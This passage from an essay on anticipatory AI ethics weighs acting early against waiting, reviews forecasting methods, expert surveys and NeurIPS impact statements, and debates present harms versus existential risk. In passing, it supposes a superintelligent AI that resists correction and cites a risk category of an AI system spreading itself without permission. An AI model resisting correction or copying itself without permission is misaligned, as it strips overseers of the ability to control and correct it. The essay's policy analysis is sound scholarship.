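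Nanotechnology also provides a better case for early knowledge. Nordmann describes ethicists who waited patiently for a real problem and eventually found one in the toxicity of nanoparticles. But in 1992 Gerald Coles, an industrial hygienist, had already warned in a letter to *Nature* that ultra-thin man-made fibers might endanger workers if the body could not break them down. In 1998 *Science* published an article on whether carbon nanotubes, a material made of such fibers, would be the next asbestos. In 2008 researchers reported that some nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and the US Environmental Protection Agency moved to enforce reviews before manufacture only around then. Coles could base his warning on the shape of the fibers and the history of asbestos, without forecasting how the industry would develop. The warning would probably have met Nordmann's standard of evidence,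 but regulators still took more than fifteen years to act on it.

Lazar answers critics such as Nordmann by arguing that a statement about what would follow from a certain capability is not a prediction that the capability will arrive, and concludes that such statements cannot plausibly add to hype. That conclusion goes too far, because all of Nordmann's examples began as conditionals, and his complaint is about what happens to conditionals once people repeat them. Conditional wording also does more to protect ethicists from criticism than to help governments. An official deciding whether to spend money on a threat needs some idea of how likely it is, which a conditional doesn't provide. Nordmann's further complaint, that speculation wastes scarce ethical concern, is a version of the distraction claim.

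Another objection is that anticipatory work becomes deterministic, a criticism Lazar makes of much writing on existential risk. History gives many reasons to doubt that a technology's properties alone determine its effects on society. Floridi and Strait recall that people first thought the telephone would mainly broadcast music. The bicycle began with a tall front wheel, then changed in response to young men who wanted to race and a general public that wanted something safer with a cushioned seat. Someone who examined only the early machines would not have foreseen most of this.

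Lazar makes the same criticism of several failed predictions about the internet and democracy. But Lazar thinks a careful ethicist can avoid determinism by describing a feature as a hazard, something that makes a bad outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Johnson's account of how engineers design things provides another reply, which is that ethicists can influence a technology's effects because people shape what it becomes. If its properties alone determined its effects, ethicists would have no reason to intervene.

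However, that reply supports the premise about influence while weakening the premise about knowledge. When people can redirect a technology more freely, there are more ways to influence it, but it is harder to predict what they will do with it. The argument is strongest for harms that people cannot easily redirect, such as radioactive waste, as long as engineers can still address them at the design stage.

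### Slow diffusion and time to react

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the matter is so urgent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject determinism and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue from earlier technological revolutions that people adopt new technologies slowly and unevenly. Before a new capability has economic effects, companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts the timescale for AI's transformative effects at decades. If that is right, many harms should become visible while they are still small, and governments can respond then.

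Some early work might also address the wrong problem. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says the essay implies that today's preparations will not fit the problem even if superintelligence does eventually threaten humanity. The reviewer notes that the argument is aimed at aggressive AI safety laws and does not extend to laws about deepfakes, lost jobs and other effects of generative AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should react nimbly to effects that nobody could foresee, rather than rely on "the false comfort of prediction".

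Lazar replies that diffusion will be uneven, with very powerful systems arriving almost overnight in some areas and slowly in others. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a software update can give hundreds of millions of people a new model in a day without changing how a hospital is organized. Harms that require only a user and a chatbot can therefore spread quickly, while harms that come from changes in how institutions work will probably take longer.

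Slow adoption doesn't guarantee a timely response. It gives people time to notice a problem, but it also gives the technology time to become entrenched, as the car did.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified the limits of the diffusion argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they apply it to jobs but not to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use a new capability without waiting for an organization to adopt it. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, they want laboratories that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better, and schools, hospitals and power grid operators to use AI to find their own security flaws.

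Kapoor and Narayanan point out that freely available programs have for years been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and that defenders made good use of them. But they admit that the early years of internet attacks were rough, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think it plausible that government action could have reduced the damage.

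Kapoor and Narayanan want people to start building resilience now, before the worst attacks happen, which is a form of early action. On misuse, they accept much of the case for acting early but disagree about which measures to take. An advantage of their approach is that it relies less on a particular forecast, so it matters less if the forecast is wrong. Screening DNA orders, for example, helps whether the dangerous design came from an AI system or a human biologist.

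### When waiting is the better bet

Suppose, for illustration, that a threat has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it were. The expected loss is 10. If acting now costs 2 and halves that expected loss, it saves 5, for a net gain of 3.

A big advantage of waiting is that it avoids the cost of false alarms. If late action also costs 2 but is taken only when the threat proves real, its expected cost is 0.2. Let r be the share of the loss that late action can still remove. The expected net gain from waiting is then 10r − 0.2, compared with 3 from acting now. Waiting is therefore better if late action can still remove more than 32% of the loss, even though early action removes 50%.

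People can also act now and then act again if the threat proves real, paying another 2 to remove the same share r of the remaining loss. The table compares the expected net gains.

| Share of the loss that late action removes | Act now only | Wait | Act now and again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 (no late action) | 3.0 (no late action) |
| 20% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 32% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
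| 50% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

When doing both is an option, waiting is best only if late action can remove more than 60% of the loss. A biased hiring program might well belong near the bottom of the table because its maker can correct it, although the applicants it has already rejected may never get those jobs. A superintelligent AI that resisted correction would belong in the top row. Much of the disagreement between Lazar and the defenders of the diffusion argument is about where other AI harms fall between these two.

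Two assumptions in the example favor waiting. The first is that people find out in time that the threat is real, though they may not if the harm builds slowly. The second is that late action costs no more than early action. If the cost rose from 2 to 20 because people had to replace a technology they already depended on, late action would have to remove more than 50% of the loss to be better than acting now.

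But the example may also understate the cost of acting now. Research and testing may cost little, but bans and licensing can cost a great deal, and in this example acting now is worse than doing nothing if it costs more than 5. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on what AI companies may release burden people who have done nothing wrong and can deprive the public of useful tools. Their example is encryption software, whose export the US government restricted because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also think that restricting AI models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

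The arithmetic is least helpful for very unlikely catastrophes. A 0.01% chance of losing 100,000 has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing 100, and acting now has the same net gain of 3. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so someone who wanted to justify a precaution could always imagine a bigger loss. Nordmann's demand for evidence that a threat is real makes the most sense in such cases, although a government that insisted on strong evidence might get it only when it was too late to act.

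## How researchers study ethical problems that do not yet exist

Researchers who want to prevent a harm can't wait to observe it, so they need other evidence. Some analyze how a new technology works and what people might build with it. Others survey experts or write scenarios, and some conferences have asked scientists to predict the effects of their own work. Most of these methods depend partly on educated guesses, and they differ mainly in who makes the guesses and how easily other people can check them.

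### Technology, artifact and application

Brey's method, anticipatory technology ethics, divides the subject into three levels. At the technology level, an ethicist examines the basic techniques and the consequences of nearly every use of them. The artifact level covers the devices and procedures people build with those techniques, and the application level covers particular people using a device for a particular purpose. The table illustrates these levels with face recognition.

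| Level | Source of information | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Engineers | Software can identify people without their cooperation |
| Artifact | Existing forecasts, then surveys of experts | A street camera that compares passers-by with a watch list |
| Application | The same, plus the ethicist's own forecasts where needed | Police use the camera at a political protest |

The ethicist then looks for conflicts between these descriptions and moral values. Brey supplies a checklist of values under four headings: harms, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. The ethicist turns each value into a checkable condition. For example, information privacy requires that people can control who gets access to information about them. A camera that identifies everyone on the street would probably not meet this condition. Next, the ethicist evaluates how serious each problem is,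 how likely it is to matter in practice, and which other values, such as security, are at stake. Designers or policymakers can then use the resulting set of issues and the arguments on each side.

This procedure lets a critic see whether a conclusion rests on a forecast or on a moral judgment. But a checklist contains only the values its writer thought of. As Brey points out, most checklists would miss the question of whether advanced robots should have rights, so ethicists should also search the literature and consult the people affected. The forecasts are a bigger problem. Brey thinks ethicists can mostly rely on engineers at the technology level, but they also have to ask which techniques engineers will develop later, and answering that also requires a forecast.

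A European project called ETICA collected ethical issues from government reports, academic journals and companies' visions of the future. Brey objected that many of these texts did not use a proper forecasting method. This way of collecting issues also tends to find the ones people already worry about.

### Impact assessments and moral scenarios

Ethical impact assessment is more practical, because it deals with one project at a time. David Wright proposed a framework for information technology in 2011. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes it as a combination of five ethical principles, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, with tools and procedures for applying them. Developers or officials describe the project, work through questions about each principle and consult the people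 the project may affect. They end up with a list of likely problems and possible changes, ideally early enough to make those changes. But because each assessment covers only one project, nobody may notice a harm that many projects cause together.

Both methods judge a future technology by today's values. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding thought this was a mistake, because technology can change what people value. People might care less about privacy, for example, once information about everyone is everywhere. Their method, which they published in 2010, produces a scenario in three steps:

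1. Describe the technology and the moral beliefs, practices and rules that currently apply to it.
2. Work out the likely debate. Researchers list what the technology's supporters promise, the objections people will probably raise and the replies to those objections, using patterns of argument from past controversies.
3. Judge which resolution of the debate is most plausible, and describe how the technology, the rules and people's beliefs would then change.

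They tried it on medical experiments with human subjects, in a scenario about molecular medicine in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030.

Brey objects that the method predicts what people will argue about, which is not the same as what is wrong. Important problems can go unnoticed inside complicated machines, while the public may get angry about something it has misunderstood. This objection is good if the aim is ethical advice, but a government may reasonably want to know what its citizens will argue about. A greater danger is that officials could use a forecast that people will stop caring about privacy to justify no longer protecting it.

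### What 29 experts expected of European AI governance

Researchers often collect experts' forecasts with a Delphi survey. In the standard version, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds, until they approach a consensus. Researchers use a Policy Delphi to bring out the options and disagreements on questions without a single correct answer.

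*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi to study the future of AI governance in Europe. The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024, as the EU was completing its AI Act. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which closed in June. Twelve answered both, so 29 experts took part in all, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and other nonprofits. Only three worked in industry.

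In the first round, the experts rated the probability and desirability of eight statements about the future. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5 (very likely or very desirable).

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU creates citizen panels or similar bodies for AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
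| Public infrastructure and open-source systems are a core part of the EU's success in AI | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 2.64 | 1.86 |
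| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the main pattern a "desirability-probability gap", meaning that experts thought the policies they most wanted were among the least likely. Global governance and citizen panels ranked first and second for desirability but scored below the midpoint for probability. The pattern didn't hold for every policy, since severe restrictions on larger models were both the least wanted and the least likely of the six policies in the table. The experts weren't pessimistic about everything, and thought it fairly unlikely that regulation would drive companies away. A panel with more people from industry might have disagreed.

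Several experts praised citizen participation in their comments, but it came last when they had to rank five aspects of AI governance. Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness ranked highest.

In the second round, experts rated ways to keep EU regulation flexible and up to date as AI changes. They agreed most strongly on giving the AI Office and national authorities enough resources for enforcement, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for importance. Updating the rules through secondary legislation came next, at 3.94. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which is not tied to particular techniques, scored 3.61, the same as the risk-based approach. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last at 3.39. The EU has relied on two of the lower-rated measures, neutral definitions and sandboxes, to keep its law from going out of date. In a separate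 question, 80% of the experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself.

Only 18 people answered the question about flexibility, and they considered every option at least somewhat useful. Their answers were also expectations about a law that authorities had not yet begun to enforce. Ojanen and colleagues doubt that the shortage of industry experts affected this result, because companies want legal certainty too. But a company can want certainty without wanting a well-funded regulator. Contrary to the usual procedure, new people joined in the second round and nobody revised their earlier answers. The study therefore shows what a small group of experts thought in the spring of 2024, but not whether discussion would have changed their minds.

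Other exercises do not use scores. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes two "forecasting studios" in which 19 senior practitioners looked for early signs of change in how people share and use data. They named developments they had noticed, discussed their causes and tested each against their own experience. One example was a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights. The official timings were on protected government networks, but the company had worked them out from where vehicles stopped. A law about who may access a dataset does not cover this. Practitioners can notice such cases before they appear in the academic literature. However, Zable and Verhulst kept only themes that came up in both studios and from several kinds of institution, so they may have discarded a real early warning that only one person had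 seen.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The largest experiment in anticipating ethical problems took place at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2018, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed using peer review to make researchers consider the harm their work might do. In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The official guidance was brief, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply.

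Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analyzed the statements in all 1,898 published papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers but only 2% for application papers. Each statement contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative", although counting words is a crude measure. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis, whereas most research teams have nobody to do such work.

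Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency was the most common topic, at 30%, though it is usually a technical goal and not an effect on society. Bias came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, jobs and productivity in 6%, and effects on the media, mainly misinformation and deepfakes, in about 6%. Only 10% mentioned when the consequences might occur, and hardly any went beyond saying whether they would be immediate. Most authors seem to have written their statements when the research was nearly finished, too late to change it.

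Researchers also spent little time on their broader impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, though 16% had asked for outside help. This is unsurprising, since the conference set no standard of quality and told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

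In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory broader impact section with a question about negative impacts in a longer checklist. By 2024, the question also covered positive impacts. Under the guidelines, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, such as from better image generators to deepfakes. They may answer "no" to the question if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answered "no" and explained only that it mentioned some benefits and did not address any harms. This omission is forgivable in statistics, where the harms may be remote.

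*Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents that create their own software tools, is a more worrying case. Its impact statement still contains a conference template's instructions, including a stock sentence that authors may copy if they see nothing to discuss. These are only two papers, but *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviewed AI music research as a whole and found that few authors wrote such statements and many who did avoided the ethical questions. It blames checklists like the one at NeurIPS for making ethics look like bureaucracy.

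A single year was too short to show whether statements change what researchers choose to study. The statements prompted some people to think about consequences, but asking for them earlier would probably have helped more than improving the wording. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes a different kind of review that Stanford University began in 2020. Researchers there must consider possible harms before they can receive certain funding, when they can still change the project and have a good reason to take the question seriously.

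### A worked example: AI agents

Lazar's method of adding a plausible capability to society roughly as it is needs no survey or checklist. The main example is the language-model agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. The argument goes like this:

1. Agents become able to complete long sequences of tasks for the people and companies that use them.
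2. Large technology companies dominate the economy, and many of them run platforms that already give them considerable power over their users.
3. Agents greatly extend what whoever directs them can do, so in this economy they will tend to concentrate power further.

Lazar presents this as a hazard, not a prediction. The last step of the argument is hasty, because an agent could also weaken a platform. A shopping agent that works for the customer can compare every store and ignore the advertisements, while one that works for the platform can steer the customer to favored sellers and also complete the purchase. The conclusion therefore depends on who controls the agent. In 2025, Lazar, Sayash Kapoor and the legal scholar Noam Kolt argued for agents that advocate for their users.

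By late 2026, agents have this capability, at least in software, where they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the strongest models for these agents. Google already ran platforms of the kind Lazar had in mind, but Anthropic and OpenAI gained their position through their models. Some of the power has therefore gone to newcomers, which Lazar did not foresee in his example. Models that anyone can download are only months behind, so customers have alternatives.

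There is also some evidence of power over information. Zable and Verhulst report that people increasingly ask AI systems about public services and their legal rights instead of consulting official sources, and that public institutions have little ability to see or correct wrong answers. But this evidence comes from practitioners' observations, and it concerns AI that answers questions more than AI that takes actions.

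The hazard looks real, and the European experts named the concentration of power in AI companies more often than any other risk to democratic societies, with 12 of the 22 choosing it in the first round. This is still a weak test of the method. The technology industry was highly concentrated before agents existed, so its concentration now doesn't show that agents contributed. And if power had spread out instead, Lazar could have replied that a hazard is only a tendency.

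### Three ways to reason about transformative AI

This method is harder to apply to transformative AI because society would change along with the technology. Lazar suggests three approaches, each more ambitious than the last.

The most cautious method is to examine someone else's vision of the future on its own terms. Some AI companies say they want to build a safe superintelligence. Lazar replies that a machine could be perfectly safe and still damage democracy, because people who left their decisions to it would lose control over their lives and perhaps the ability to govern themselves. A company that has not considered how the public would control such a machine is therefore already putting democracy at risk. This argument needs no forecast, because it concerns an aim that companies have today. The method is an unreliable guide to what will happen, since a company's vision may be wrong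 or partly advertising. It also misses any danger that nobody's vision includes.

A less cautious approach is to forecast what transformative AI might do and then look for existing ideas that would no longer work. Moral and political theories generally assume that people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another. AI agents that counted as moral persons could copy themselves or merge, which would make a rule like one person, one vote unworkable. Markets and money might also need new rules if agents traded far faster than people can. Lazar wants this work to specify what future philosophers will have to rebuild. The approach is fairly reliable as long as it only identifies an assumption and a capability that would break it. It becomes unreliable when it depends on a disputed premise, such as that AI systems will be moral persons, or when someone tries to design a replacement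 before knowing which assumptions have failed.

The most ambitious approach is to work out an ethics, or even a whole political theory, for a world with transformative AI. This means tracing how present society would turn into the new one, and errors accumulate quickly. Suppose the account has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole account then has only about a one in three chance of being right, and few steps in a forecast of social change can be predicted with even 80% confidence. Lazar defends this approach by arguing that holding the rest of society constant would be an even bigger mistake if AI were about to change all of it. That may be true, but it doesn't make the later steps any more reliable. The early steps are more useful because people can check whether they are happening while there is still time to change course.

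## The argument for putting present harms first

A researcher who documents a wrongful arrest doesn't need a five-step forecast, because the arrest has already happened. The case for putting such harms first builds on this advantage and has four premises:

1. There is good evidence of present harms.
2. Investigators can identify the victims and the people responsible.
3. People can test whether a remedy works.
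4. Talk about AI's future power serves the companies that sell it.

Good evidence, known victims and testable remedies all make work on present harms more likely to help somebody. The point about companies is a reason to distrust putting future harms first. None of the premises is about the relative size of present and future harms, and most of the best objections begin with that omission.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out much of this case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms. They take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, hypothetical AI with general mental abilities) get too much attention while highly capable models already need governing.

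### Evidence, victims and remedies

An AlgorithmWatch project examined the safeguards meant to stop language models from spreading election misinformation. Loi and colleagues report that the safeguards did not effectively recognize and protect regional candidates during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. A candidate can complain to the company about a failure like this, and anyone can repeat the test after the company changes its software, whereas nobody can check a plan for controlling superintelligent AI in the same way.

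But good evidence of a harm doesn't mean the harm is large. Investigators find problems where they look for them, and they look more in some countries than others. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither stories of apocalypse nor a focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to the global South. Evidence of an irreversible harm, such as human extinction, can also arrive too late to prevent it.

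The premise that present harms have identifiable victims and culprits only half distinguishes them from future risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts who was responsible for dealing with each of 24 AI risks, including several that are still mostly hypothetical. For nearly all of them, the experts gave high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments. So people can also say who ought to act on a future risk, though they can't name its victims. That matters a great deal for compensation but much less for prevention, as with vaccination programs, which save people nobody will ever be able to identify.

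A bigger advantage of starting with present harms is that people can test remedies on the systems that cause them. Safety researchers can experiment on current models, but a remedy that works on today's model may fail on a much stronger one. Testing also weakens the case for putting present harms first, because a harm that people can fix by trial and error, such as a biased hiring program, is one they can also fix later. Supporters of the present-focused approach think society has been far too willing to let rejected applicants suffer from the delay.

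### Should the worst outcome come first?

The severity objection is that a small chance of losing everything can matter more than a certain but limited harm. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Loi and colleagues argue against longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Like Baum's ethical futurists, longtermists count future lives equally with present ones, so by their calculation even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is an opinion rather than an observed frequency, and that the method may be biased toward dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. They offer another chain, in which human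 rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, but admit that their charge of bias needs empirical research. They also object that dignity and justice can't be included in the calculation, so it favors one moral theory while appearing neutral.

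These are good reasons to distrust longtermist arithmetic, but the severity objection doesn't depend on it. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would be an expected loss of about 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. The 1% would still be a guess, but a government that refuses to guess and spends nothing on the danger is acting as if the chance were close to zero. The alternative chain is also a forecast with several uncertain steps, and it is more like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis than the study of documented harms.

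Arguments from rights do not always favor putting present harms first, either. Extinction would violate everybody's right to life, and Bajgar and Horenovsky propose negative human rights (rights against interference, such as the right not to be tortured) as a basis for long-term AI safety. The disagreement is about whether a wrong happening to someone now creates a stronger duty than a possible wrong to many more people. Someone who thinks it does can put present harms first without thinking that catastrophe is especially unlikely.

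### What a review of 81 papers found

The present-harm argument gains some support if the case for existential risk is badly made. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how well the academic literature makes that case. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 entries, then removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, leaving 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper for how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it assumed about the rest of the world.

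Many papers defined AI through competition with humans, in games or on tests. Many also tied the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Calculated probabilities were common. One paper suggested 5% as the highest acceptable risk, and another claimed that one kind of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. But almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize.

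The criticism of missing social conditions is convincing, and Lazar makes a similar one. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a claim can be true even if people have argued badly for it. As Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, the review also excludes the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate the debate. A search for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI" will also miss technical papers on controlling AI that don't use them. One of the few papers the reviewers praise argued that slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity made runaway progress in AI unlikely, but AI has since advanced very quickly.

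### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk is a convenient subject for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their business. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and losing control of it would make profits a minor concern for everyone. In the meantime, a company can look responsible by funding safety research while it avoids accountability for the harm it does now.

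The claim that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation overlooks the risk that governments might respond to the warnings with more regulation. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety testing of AI models and made large technology companies liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies.

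Companies can also use the opposite argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) include Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among the critics of existential-risk talk. Clegg said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. The paper also points out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Bareis and colleagues even say that Marc Andreessen, an investor they describe as an accelerationist, helped bring existential risk into American policy. People who want AI to develop faster have little obvious reason to do that.

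Companies do benefit when people believe their products are about to become enormously powerful, which is a reason to check what executives say against other evidence. But nobody can tell from this whether the danger is real, because a self-serving claim can still be true.

### What worries AI researchers

Supporters of the present-focused approach can also appeal to the opinions of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers from 92 countries, conducted in June and July 2024. A team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis uses 4,260 completed responses.

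One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted each of the 3,718 answers by hand into up to three categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% were about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative risks, and conclude that policymakers should work on the problems the public already worries about.

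The figure is easy to misread. Respondents could name only one main worry, so the other 97% or so may include many people who take existential risk seriously. Other safety-related answers went into separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted more than once. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, has written that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. The main topics of the AI ethics community look just as small when counted separately, with bias at 4.5%, privacy at 4.0% and inequality at 3.8%.

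The most common answers don't clearly belong to either approach. Someone who worries about malicious use might mean recent fraud or a future biological weapon, and Karanam notes that few respondents gave specific cases. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). The answers date from mid-2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

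Researchers were more optimistic overall than these worries might suggest. Some 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, compared with only 57% of the British public in a separate survey. But the two groups agreed on the three most common harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

### What risk experts expect

For the 24-risk study, Saeri and colleagues recruited a different group, 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and asked them a different question in a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025. Unlike the panel on European governance, these experts could revise their ratings between rounds, and 214 completed all three.

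For each risk in their area of expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

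| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

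Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With safeguards, none fell below 5%, and five, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10%. These results don't fit a simple ranking of present harms above future ones, because the risks include both false information, which is already a problem, and dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to spread itself without permission.

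These numbers are probably too high. The experts were not trained forecasters, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The $100 billion threshold is also far below the end of civilization, and according to the study, some of these risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

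When the experts could choose any three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, they spread their votes widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation with 22.1%. Both surveys therefore put hostile uses of AI and false information near the top. But the London survey measured which risks come to mind first, while the Delphi survey measured how severe the harm might be. A person can reasonably worry most about fraud while thinking a weapon would do more damage.

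### The distraction claim

Some people would accept that both present and future harms matter and still object to public warnings about extinction, because they think attention to future AI risks reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. This distraction claim is about cause and effect, unlike the argument about severity, so evidence could settle it.

Critics who say that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms have usually done so in interviews and opinion pieces, with little detail about how the distraction works. Swoboda and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reasoning as a claim that such talk has four effects, which in turn distract people. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction. The table summarizes their answers to the first two questions.

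| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Does existential-risk talk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | Partly. Academics and others are also prominent | Probably not. Executives already had money and power |
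| Companies turn public discussion toward future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not. Companies seem to use other tactics |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. California and the Biden administration both acted on present harms | The evidence points the other way, since Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk |

These effects would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. More investment in AI could pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives who lobby for self-regulation could delay action on present harms, but executives in other industries do the same without mentioning extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a company could cause some distraction if it talked only about distant dangers and belittled current ones.

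They are most convincing about investment, because the success of ChatGPT plausibly explains both the spending and the alarm. Their evidence about companies is thinner. They mention that Google's chief executive publicly called its image generator's biased outputs "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. Neither example shows what companies say to lawmakers in private. California's laws on deepfakes show that attention to catastrophe didn't stop all other legislation, but not what the legislature would have done without SB 1047. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

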